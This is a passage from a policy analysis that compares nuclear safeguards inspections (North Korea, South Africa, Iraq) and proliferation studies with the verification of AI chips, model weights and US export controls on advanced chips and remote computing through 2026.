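Inspectors dealt with this by also comparing the isotopes in the separated plutonium with those in the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. Separation always leaves a little plutonium in the waste, so product and waste from the same fuel should have the same mix of isotopes. In North Korea they matched neither each other nor the fuel's declared history, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Hans Blix, the director general, compared them to "two gloves which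 don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch meant there had to be other plutonium and other waste that North Korea had not declared.

None of this showed how much plutonium was missing, because an isotope ratio is the same in a gram as in a kilogram. Inspectors needed the rest of the waste to determine the quantity. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Separating the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb would therefore produce about 1,600 cubic metres.

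Satellite images suggested where North Korea might be storing undeclared nuclear waste. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited one suspected site, which their hosts called a one-storey building and which contained some military equipment. Images taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. At a second site, whose layout resembled a nuclear waste store near Baghdad, someone had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

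North Korea refused access to both sites. It said they were military, and objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from the United States, a hostile power. A country at odds with the United States has reason to fear that inspections will serve as cover for spying. But the agency had found the mismatch in its own samples before it turned to the images. It also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples.

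On 9 February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, the first it had sought at an undeclared site. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which in May invited it to comply. The agency had completed its procedure in about three months, but its inspectors had still not seen the waste.

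The fuel inside the home-built reactor was the one remaining source of evidence. The operators had shut the reactor down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, when they could have removed some or all of its fuel. By measuring selected rods and recording their positions, inspectors could have estimated how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and so whether an earlier load was missing. The IAEA proposed a way to unload the rods that would preserve this information. Instead, in May 1994, North Korea unloaded them so quickly and in such disorder that, Fischer writes, it became virtually impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history.

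That October the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the nuclear programme under inspection, in exchange for two modern power reactors and supplies of oil. The agreement postponed access to the two waste sites, in practice by at least five to seven years. According to Fischer, the United States decided that it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium production but not further production. That choice was defensible, but it left open how much plutonium North Korea had already produced.

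### South Africa's records

In February 1990 South Africa's president ordered the dismantling of the country's nuclear weapons, whose existence was still secret. South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect 68 days later. By 6 September, ten days before the agreement took effect, the weapons organisation had melted down all its highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa's initial report listed nuclear material but did not mention the weapons.

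South Africa's pilot enrichment plant made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989 without inspection. The IAEA's member states later asked the agency to check that South Africa's declaration was complete, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how it tried. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The IAEA team wanted more, and obtained the accounts, the import history and the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Many records went back to the mid-1970s, and the team could examine them only because South Africa had kept them far longer than the required five years.

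The main test was a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. All the uranium-235 that enters a plant must leave it in the enriched product, in the leftover depleted uranium or as losses. The plant had measured its product well, but its managers had been less concerned with the depleted uranium because it was worth little. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium puts the balance off by 10 kilograms.

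The balance showed an apparent discrepancy, and so did the balance for a second, larger plant. The team still reported in September 1992 that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

The inspectors used hand calculators to work through fifteen years of operations. They also had the FBI and laboratories in other countries date the ink in samples of the records, and the ages fitted the records. One inspector told PNNL that he had never doubted the records, because nobody could have faked the habits of so many record keepers. The ink is better evidence, but such habits would be hard to invent for thousands of pages.

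On 24 March 1993 President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons, with a seventh unfinished, and given them up. Officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before. IAEA inspectors had already visited the military site in the Kalahari where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests, and had found no evidence of testing there. South Africa had indeed never used the shafts, but the inspectors had missed what the site was for. The team's leader later said that the agency would have had to raise the matter itself, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. The matter is not mentioned in the 1992 report, so this may be hindsight.

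After the announcement, the team returned with weapons experts. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they examined many thousands of records. South African staff explained particular periods of operation and supplied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant. This information reduced the discrepancy to within normal measurement uncertainty. The agency concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. It did not publish how many kilograms remained unexplained, which makes the conclusion hard for an outsider to test.

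Accounts differ on how the figures came to match. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, attributes the match to counting weapons uranium that South Africa had not previously reported. The IAEA's 1993 audit, which is more direct evidence, found that all of this uranium was already under safeguards when the agreement took effect.

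Some gaps remained, because nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, and the larger plant's balance still needed work. In its statement for 2010, 19 years after the safeguards agreement, the IAEA first included South Africa among the countries where it could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, Heinonen writes.

Cooperation clearly helped, but inspectors are most likely to get it from states with the least left to hide. South Africa promised in writing to give inspectors access "anytime, anyplace", and without its engineers' explanations the discrepancy might never have shrunk. It had already given up its weapons and wanted others to believe that it had. North Korea had nothing to gain from a full account if it was hiding plutonium.

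### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors at least had the main plants on their list in both of those countries, but not in Iraq. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement and accepted inspections while running a large secret weapons programme, partly near the research sites that inspectors visited. Inspectors could have accounted for all the declared nuclear material and still missed the programme. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, recounts that it came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War.

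Iraq's defeat also gave inspectors powers they would not normally have. Kelley (2023), who took part in weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, documents how different the three cases were. They give no single model for the next one, and much of the experience has been poorly preserved.

The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing agreements, but others required new legal powers. According to the IAEA, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to supplement safeguards agreements and extend the search to possible undeclared material and activities. Under such protocols, countries also declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as those next to nuclear plants, and inspectors can visit suspicious places without the political confrontation of a special inspection.

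Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the system where a country has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. That is encouraging, although a programme that stayed secret would not be among the known failures. A protocol also doesn't restore records a country has already destroyed.

### Which traces AI leaves

Late inspectors of AI would have some of the same kinds of evidence, but much less of it would be physical.

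| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces of past work | Waste and isotope ratios | Almost none once the work stops | None from copying |
| Records held by others | Shipping papers, satellite images | Sales records, serial numbers, electricity bills | Perhaps network records |
| Records held by the operator | Production accounts | Logs of jobs and users | Logs of training and file access |
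| Can inspectors draw up a balance? | Yes, atoms must go somewhere | Yes, for the chips but not their use | No, copying leaves the original unchanged |

Electricity records are the closest counterpart to South Africa's production data. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed would need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the chips alone would use about 20 gigawatt-hours. If a data centre full of H100s used 5 gigawatt-hours during a monitoring gap, it could not have performed much more than a quarter of those operations. Newer chips can perform more operations with the same electricity, so inspectors would also need to know which chips the data centre had.

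This limits the quantity of computing but reveals little about its purpose. South Africa's pilot plant only enriched uranium, but a data centre can use the same electricity to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Afterwards, its chips contain no physical trace like americium to show which it did.

Purchase records and serial numbers can help establish whether a declaration of chips is complete. The IAEA team in South Africa did something similar when it compared the numbers on surviving bomb parts with the logbooks for each weapon. The manufacturer keeps its own sales records, so the recipient can't destroy them, but they become less useful once chips pass through resellers or smugglers. Buyers may also resist disclosure, as South Africa did when it withheld shipping documents to protect the identity of its uranium suppliers.

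Only logs are likely to show what the chips were doing, and they are the easiest evidence to lose. An operator can delete or alter them, and inspectors can't date a digital file by testing its ink, as they can with a paper record. Logs are much stronger evidence if an outsider received a copy, or a cryptographic fingerprint of one, at the time. It would therefore be worth requiring operators to keep records during a monitoring gap, even before anyone can inspect them. South Africa's records survived without such a rule, but inspectors can't count on that happening elsewhere.

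Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying large-scale AI development could become no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have managed. He recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can strengthen quickly, as they did with nuclear safeguards. But he notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. His proposal also relies on mechanisms built into chips, which cannot provide evidence of computing done before they were working, so it would help more with future monitoring gaps than with past ones.

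An inspector can confirm in minutes that a declared file of model weights is identical to a reference copy, but it may be impossible to establish that every copy has been declared. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single portable drive. Copying it uses up no material and creates no waste, and the absence of a log entry doesn't prove that nobody made a copy.

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem too and did not solve it. After checking South Africa's weapons records, they trucked the records into the desert and burned them so that nobody could use them to build another bomb. The team's leader admitted that they could not know whether other copies existed. The inspectors could accept that risk because a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, which they could measure. Someone with a copy of a model's weights, however, needs only enough chips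 to run the model.

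## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance and how far they apply to AI

Historians write about CIRUS and Dimona because those transfers went wrong, so such cases can't show how often nuclear help leads to nuclear weapons. To estimate this, political scientists have compared many countries over several decades. They have fairly good evidence that help with the most sensitive technology raised the risk of nuclear weapons spreading, but they disagree about whether ordinary civilian help did too.

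### Studies that found a link

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, so civilian aid can give a country a head start. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann gives the example of Iran, which secretly experimented between 1988 and 1992 with extracting plutonium from fuel pellets it had irradiated in its Tehran research reactor.

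In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) looked only at "sensitive" assistance, meaning help designing or building nuclear weapons, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Kroenig counted twelve recipients. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

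To compare recipients with other countries, Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model. It estimates how different factors multiply the risk that a country without nuclear weapons will acquire them at a given time:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk, each x is a characteristic of the country, and each b is that characteristic's weight. For sensitive assistance, x is 1 if the country has ever received any and 0 otherwise. With controls for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade, the weight was 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, recipients faced roughly eight times the risk, an increase of 711%. The standard error of 0.641 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 28 times.

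Kroenig's reasons for such an effect are that recipients can copy a proven design, avoid some of the cost and the trial and error, and perhaps finish before other countries can react. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

Countries receive nuclear assistance from the IAEA as well as from governments, as Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) note in introducing Brown and Kaplow's study of the agency's technical cooperation programme. According to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were also more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

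### Miller's study of power programmes

Miller's own results suggest the opposite. Miller used data on 6,198 country-years (one country observed for one year) from 1954 to 2000 to test whether countries with a nuclear power programme were more likely to seek weapons. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.20% for other countries. When only running reactors are counted, the chance is lower for countries with one (0.17%) than for those without (0.25%). Multiplying these percentages by the numbers of country-years gives 15 starts in total. Four were in countries with a reactor running or under construction, and only one of those four was in a country with a running reactor.

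Miller then ran nine regressions, combining three measures of a power programme with three sets of control variables. Seven gave a negative effect, but no effect was clearly different from zero. With controls for wealth and industry, having a reactor running or under construction multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.24. Miller acknowledges that an effect is hard to detect with so few starts. The results are therefore consistent with a modest increase in risk, but they don't support a large one.

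Power programmes also made little difference to whether countries that wanted weapons got them. Four of the nine countries with power programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. But this comparison depends heavily on North Korea, which Miller counts as having no power programme, although it briefly had power reactors under construction. Moving it to the other group changes the success rates from 44% with a programme and 38% without to 50% and 29%.

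### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts.

| Example | Fuhrmann | Kroenig | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nuclear scientists | Yes | No | No |
| A research reactor | Yes | No | No |
| A power reactor | Yes | No | Yes, once construction starts |
| A plant for extracting plutonium | Yes, if for civilian use | Yes | No |
| A nuclear weapon design | No | Yes | No |
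| A nuclear power agreement that leads to no construction | Yes | No | No |

These choices affect how individual countries are classified. India is not among Kroenig's twelve recipients, because CIRUS was a research reactor. Miller objects that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. That is a good reason not to treat an agreement as a power programme, but it does not address Fuhrmann's claim that training and research reactors also raise the risk.

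Kroenig's data are evidence against that claim. In a separate check, countries that had received help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig suggests the Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain this, because under it countries give up the option of building weapons in return for civilian help.

Selection is another problem, because countries that want weapons look for help, which makes the help appear more dangerous than it is. Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a separate study, Fuhrmann found that they mostly help their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. A country that shares a powerful enemy with its supplier may want a bomb regardless of the help. The order of events matters too, because France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started building power reactors after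 they had started weapons programmes. Miller therefore measures power programmes a year before the outcome.

To address selection, Kroenig matched recipients to countries with similar wealth, industry and rivalries that had received no sensitive help, and the estimated effect rose to nearly 13 times. But this matching cannot account for whether a government privately wanted a bomb. Kroenig's comparison among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes handles this better, and it gave an estimate of only 4.4 times. Selection may have inflated the original figure, or sensitive assistance may also encourage countries to start weapons programmes, an effect this narrower comparison leaves out.

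All the estimates rest on few cases. Kroenig's main model uses nine explanatory variables to account for at most nine acquisitions. The result remains statistically significant if China, Israel or Pakistan is removed, but not if any two of them are. Miller's results are fragile too. Before controls for wealth and industry, the link between power programmes and weapons programmes has a p-value of 0.09, meaning that a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time if there were no real one. Iran's power programme was dormant when its weapons programme began, and without Iran the p-value rises to 0.26.

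The choice of outcome probably matters less. Kroenig's main analysis measures which states acquired nuclear weapons, while Fuhrmann and Miller also examine which states tried to. Whether a state tries depends more on what its government wants, and whether it succeeds depends more on what it can build. But Kroenig reports similar results for the stages before acquisition.

Kroenig's 711% figure is much less reliable than his basic finding, which is still easy to believe because a plant that produces bomb material removes the hardest step in making a bomb.

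### Assistance before and after safeguards

These findings concern nuclear assistance in general and bear only indirectly on its timing, because none of them separates transfers that came before safeguards from those that came after. Kroenig records whether a country has ever received sensitive help, and Miller records whether it has a power reactor, but neither records whether inspectors had access at the time. Fuhrmann's main finding pools agreements from 1950, before the IAEA existed, with those from later decades, when inspection was common.

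A direct test would need an extra term in Kroenig's model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁A + b₂AU + …)

A would be 1 once a country had received assistance, and U would be 1 while nobody could inspect what it had received. The weight b₂ would measure the additional risk during a monitoring gap. But only three recipients acquired weapons in Kroenig's data, far too few to estimate b₂ with any confidence.

Brown and Kaplow found a link between IAEA assistance and weapons even though recipients had, at least in principle, to accept safeguards on that assistance. Safeguards on supplied items may do little about the knowledge that comes with them, although selection could also explain the result.

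Miller's explanation for the weak effect of power programmes is more relevant to monitoring. A power programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and it makes sanctions more damaging because most countries depend on imported fuel. For example, most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

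To test the first part of this explanation, Miller used 60 declassified US assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. American analysts underestimated progress in 15% of the assessments of countries with power programmes, compared with 52% for countries without them. But they overestimated it in 48% of assessments of the first group and 15% of the second. They were correct about as often for both groups (37% and 33%), so greater scrutiny mostly replaced underestimates with overestimates. The declassified files may be unrepresentative. Countries that pursued weapons alongside a power programme faced US sanctions in 29% of years, compared with 9% for those without one.

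If Miller is right, power programmes rarely led to weapons partly because outsiders were watching and suppliers could still withhold something. The finding would then offer no reassurance about a transfer that nobody monitors and after which the supplier has nothing left to withhold.

### The nuclear analogy for AI

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sets out the main objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Software is intangible and hard to detect. Private companies dominate AI development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI is also changing faster, and no event has produced the kind of agreement about its dangers that followed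 the bombing of Hiroshima.

These differences mean that the effect sizes cannot be applied to AI. Kroenig could date each acquisition because a nuclear test or a first assembled weapon is a fairly definite event. No similar event marks when someone starts using a general-purpose model to cause harm, and most recipients will never do so. Without an agreed outcome to measure, researchers cannot estimate an AI equivalent of the eightfold increase in risk.

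An even bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. Kroenig describes the spread of nuclear weapons as partly a chain of assistance. The Soviet Union helped China from 1958, China helped Pakistan in the 1980s, and Pakistan then helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. This took about forty years, and the recipients still needed plants, materials and trained staff. A recipient of model weights can become a supplier the same day. The weights also contain the results of the developer's trial and error, so the next recipient does not need visiting technicians. Kroenig's reasons why assistance matters therefore apply more strongly to weights than to most nuclear equipment, although his statistical estimates do not carry over to AI.

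Private ownership weakens the restraints that Miller describes. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel for the most common type of power reactor, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export conditions. An AI company that publishes its weights gives up this kind of control over recipients. Computing hardware is more like nuclear supply. Sastry and colleagues, in a work that Hatz reviews, argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. But Sastry and colleagues add that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

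Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy for purposes that do not need a close likeness. Researchers can use nuclear concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, to describe how AI rivals might behave and where the two fields differ. The works Hatz reviews also draw warnings from nuclear history. Boudreaux concludes from the failed American plan of 1946 that rivals will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime bomb project, and argues that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to raise because governments once seriously discussed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities.

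AI policy can also draw lessons from nuclear institutions, especially the regulation of power plants. Wasil and colleagues propose requiring AI developers to show that certain risks stay below preset limits, as nuclear operators must. Ortega recommends deciding before an accident which kinds of incident companies must report. Neither proposal depends on AI being similar to nuclear material.

Hatz's case for limited use is persuasive, but the review can't show that the lessons are correct. It included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so it was unlikely to include researchers who consider the comparison useless. Hatz also counts discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a benefit of the analogy. That is reasonable, but it means almost any result would count in the analogy's favor.

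*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) examines whether AI could help countries build nuclear weapons in secret. It defines a proliferator's advantage as P(t) − D(t), where P is the ability to avoid detection and D is the ability to detect. It assumes that P starts at 20 and rises smoothly, while D starts at 50 and rises in occasional jumps. If D stayed at 50, P would overtake it after doubling about 1.3 times. These numbers are only illustrative, but detection has improved in jumps before. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of a Pakistani smuggling network led to better analysis of trade and shipping data. If AI monitoring develops in the same way, when effective checks begin may depend on when the first serious failure comes to light.

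## AI chips and rented computing power since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has revised the restrictions almost every year, often because buyers and sellers had found loopholes in the previous version. As a result, the dates of the monitoring gaps are unusually well documented. Some gaps opened because a rule was too narrow, and others because the government withdrew or relaxed a rule.

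### What each rule left open

| Date | Change in US rules | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China | Powerful chips with slower connections; rented computing |
| November 2023 | New performance test; licences for more countries | Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20; rented computing, as companies read the rule |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule announced, with worldwide licensing | Everything new in it until May |
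| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Rented computing |
| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Rented computing, with no replacement rule |
| July 2025 | H20 restrictions lifted | Use of H20s inside China |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Most use after delivery |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Data centres in the United States; smaller rentals |

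The 2022 controls judged a chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced connection speed with performance density, roughly a chip's performance for its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries. The change took effect on 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so the first gap lasted about thirteen months, and the chips sold during it stayed in China.

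Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. The sales were lawful, so estimates of smuggling exclude them, but they supplied about 290 times the computing power at which BIS now starts to restrict rentals.

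The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. The following month, the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips in China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). The fee gave the government a financial interest in how many chips were sold, but no information about how they were used. By then China was restricting H20 imports.

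The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and caps for many others (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Data centre operators could have earned a general authorisation if they met security conditions and reported to BIS. The largest of these authorisations required companies to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS would therefore have received some information from data centres after delivery, as well as from exporters before it.

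BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, just as exporters were due to start complying. Industry and several allied governments had objected to its effects, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). National Law Review (2026) notes that BIS advised exporters, for the time being, to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Even if half of that power went to cooling and other equipment, the rest could run about 7,000 H100s. Developers could do useful training in a much smaller data centre without attracting this scrutiny.

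### Licences for the H200

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China and began to review applications case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) sets the conditions. A chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000, which admits the H200 (15,832) and, narrowly, AMD's MI325X (20,919). An exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The applicant must also list remote users connected with China and seven other places, and the recipient must screen its own customers.

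Under these conditions, BIS learns much more about the chips than about how they are used. The laboratory can confirm that an H200 performs as specified, but its work ends before the chip leaves the country. After delivery, BIS relies mainly on the Chinese recipient to keep out unauthorised users. BIS also kept its presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. On paper, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, where American officials could probably inspect them more easily.

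Few chips seem to have moved under the new policy. The trade publication Forkast reports that the United States approved sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but that the deals stalled while Chinese regulators considered them. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

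While these rules changed, Chinese companies could apparently rent the chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, said Malaysia's government was checking the reports. If they are correct, the only things that crossed a border were data and, later, model weights.

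The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aimed to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the agency's current name for AI.) The rule also removed the control on model weights.

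The main test is who will use the computing power. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives covered customers access to more than 12 million TPP. A covered customer is a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold corresponds to 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s.

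BIS counts the computing power that covered customers can use, not the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. But a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold.

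The seller must also obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether any are under Chinese ownership or control. If the operator will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company.

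This is a sensible way to obtain information that BIS could not collect alone, and treating silence as a warning sign removes an incentive not to ask. But the seller receives only the operator's own records, so a data centre can pass the check with good paperwork and an inaccurate account of who its customers are.

Owners must get authorisation when installed chips change use, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A seller that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, ending on 17 February 2027. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not specify which prohibition this licence would lift, so operators must decide whether to apply without knowing exactly which rule they would break without one.

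A separate requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report naming the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Those reports could eventually help inspectors check whether a data centre's declaration of its chips is complete. Holland & Knight also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the other law firms' summaries do not mention.

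The most disputed part of the rule concerns past deployments. In 2023 BIS required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. It now maintains that this always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power, and that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls this account contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, and Congress never passed the bill. Even on BIS's reading, a Chinese company could have rented 40% of an enormous data centre without triggering the 2023 requirement.

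The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. An American cloud company could therefore need a licence to serve a Chinese customer from Malaysia but not to provide the same service from Texas. This is a large gap if the aim is to deny Chinese companies computing power, but a smaller one if the aim is monitoring, since American authorities can more easily demand records from a domestic operator.

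The rule also exempts data centres that serve covered customers only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The exporter must report the arrangement, but the same chips could train other kinds of models, so the exemption again depends on knowing how they are used.

Congress may soon add to the rule. Lawmakers have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, which still has to pass. Eastland reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The act also covers remote access, which might settle some of the doubts about the agency's authority.

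### What 758 chips could do in eighteen months

The upper limit of 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations for 758 H100s over eighteen months, roughly the time between the Diffusion Rule's abandonment and its successor, assumed that the chips always ran at peak speed. A more realistic figure is:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

= 758 × (9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (4.73 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵

The calculation uses the H100's peak speed for 16-bit operations. It assumes 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips average 40% of that speed and lose the rest to waiting for data and other overheads. It also assumes that all 758 chips run continuously throughout the period. The result is proportional to each of these assumptions, so 20% utilisation would halve it. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed and could raise the result to about 2.8 × 10²⁵.

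Lawmakers have often used 10²⁶ training operations to identify the most demanding AI models. The cluster would perform about a seventh of that number in eighteen months and would need ten and a half years to reach it. Reaching it in eighteen months would take about 5,300 H100s. By this measure, the new threshold is cautious, because it covers clusters far too small to train such a model in that time.

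It looks less cautious compared with Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which took fewer operations than that. A company that could use 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations could also train several smaller models or improve an existing one. Eight unconnected operators, each renting out slightly less than the threshold, could together supply 10²⁶ operations in eighteen months. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, but the customer could give each operator a different job.

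### Estimates of diverted chips

Chips smuggled into China leave even less evidence of their use than rented ones, because nobody outside knows where they are. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. At 40% utilisation, 660,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than five days, although chips scattered among many buyers could not work together like that.

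Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts with diversions that prosecutors or journalists have alleged, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected cases. The median assumption, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diversion is detected. This rate is very uncertain, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The method produced a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

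The second method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers in restricted chips by the number of chips each sells, then adding an allowance for sales that bypass dealers. For 2024, the model assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method's median estimate was about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the first because it rests on specific cases.

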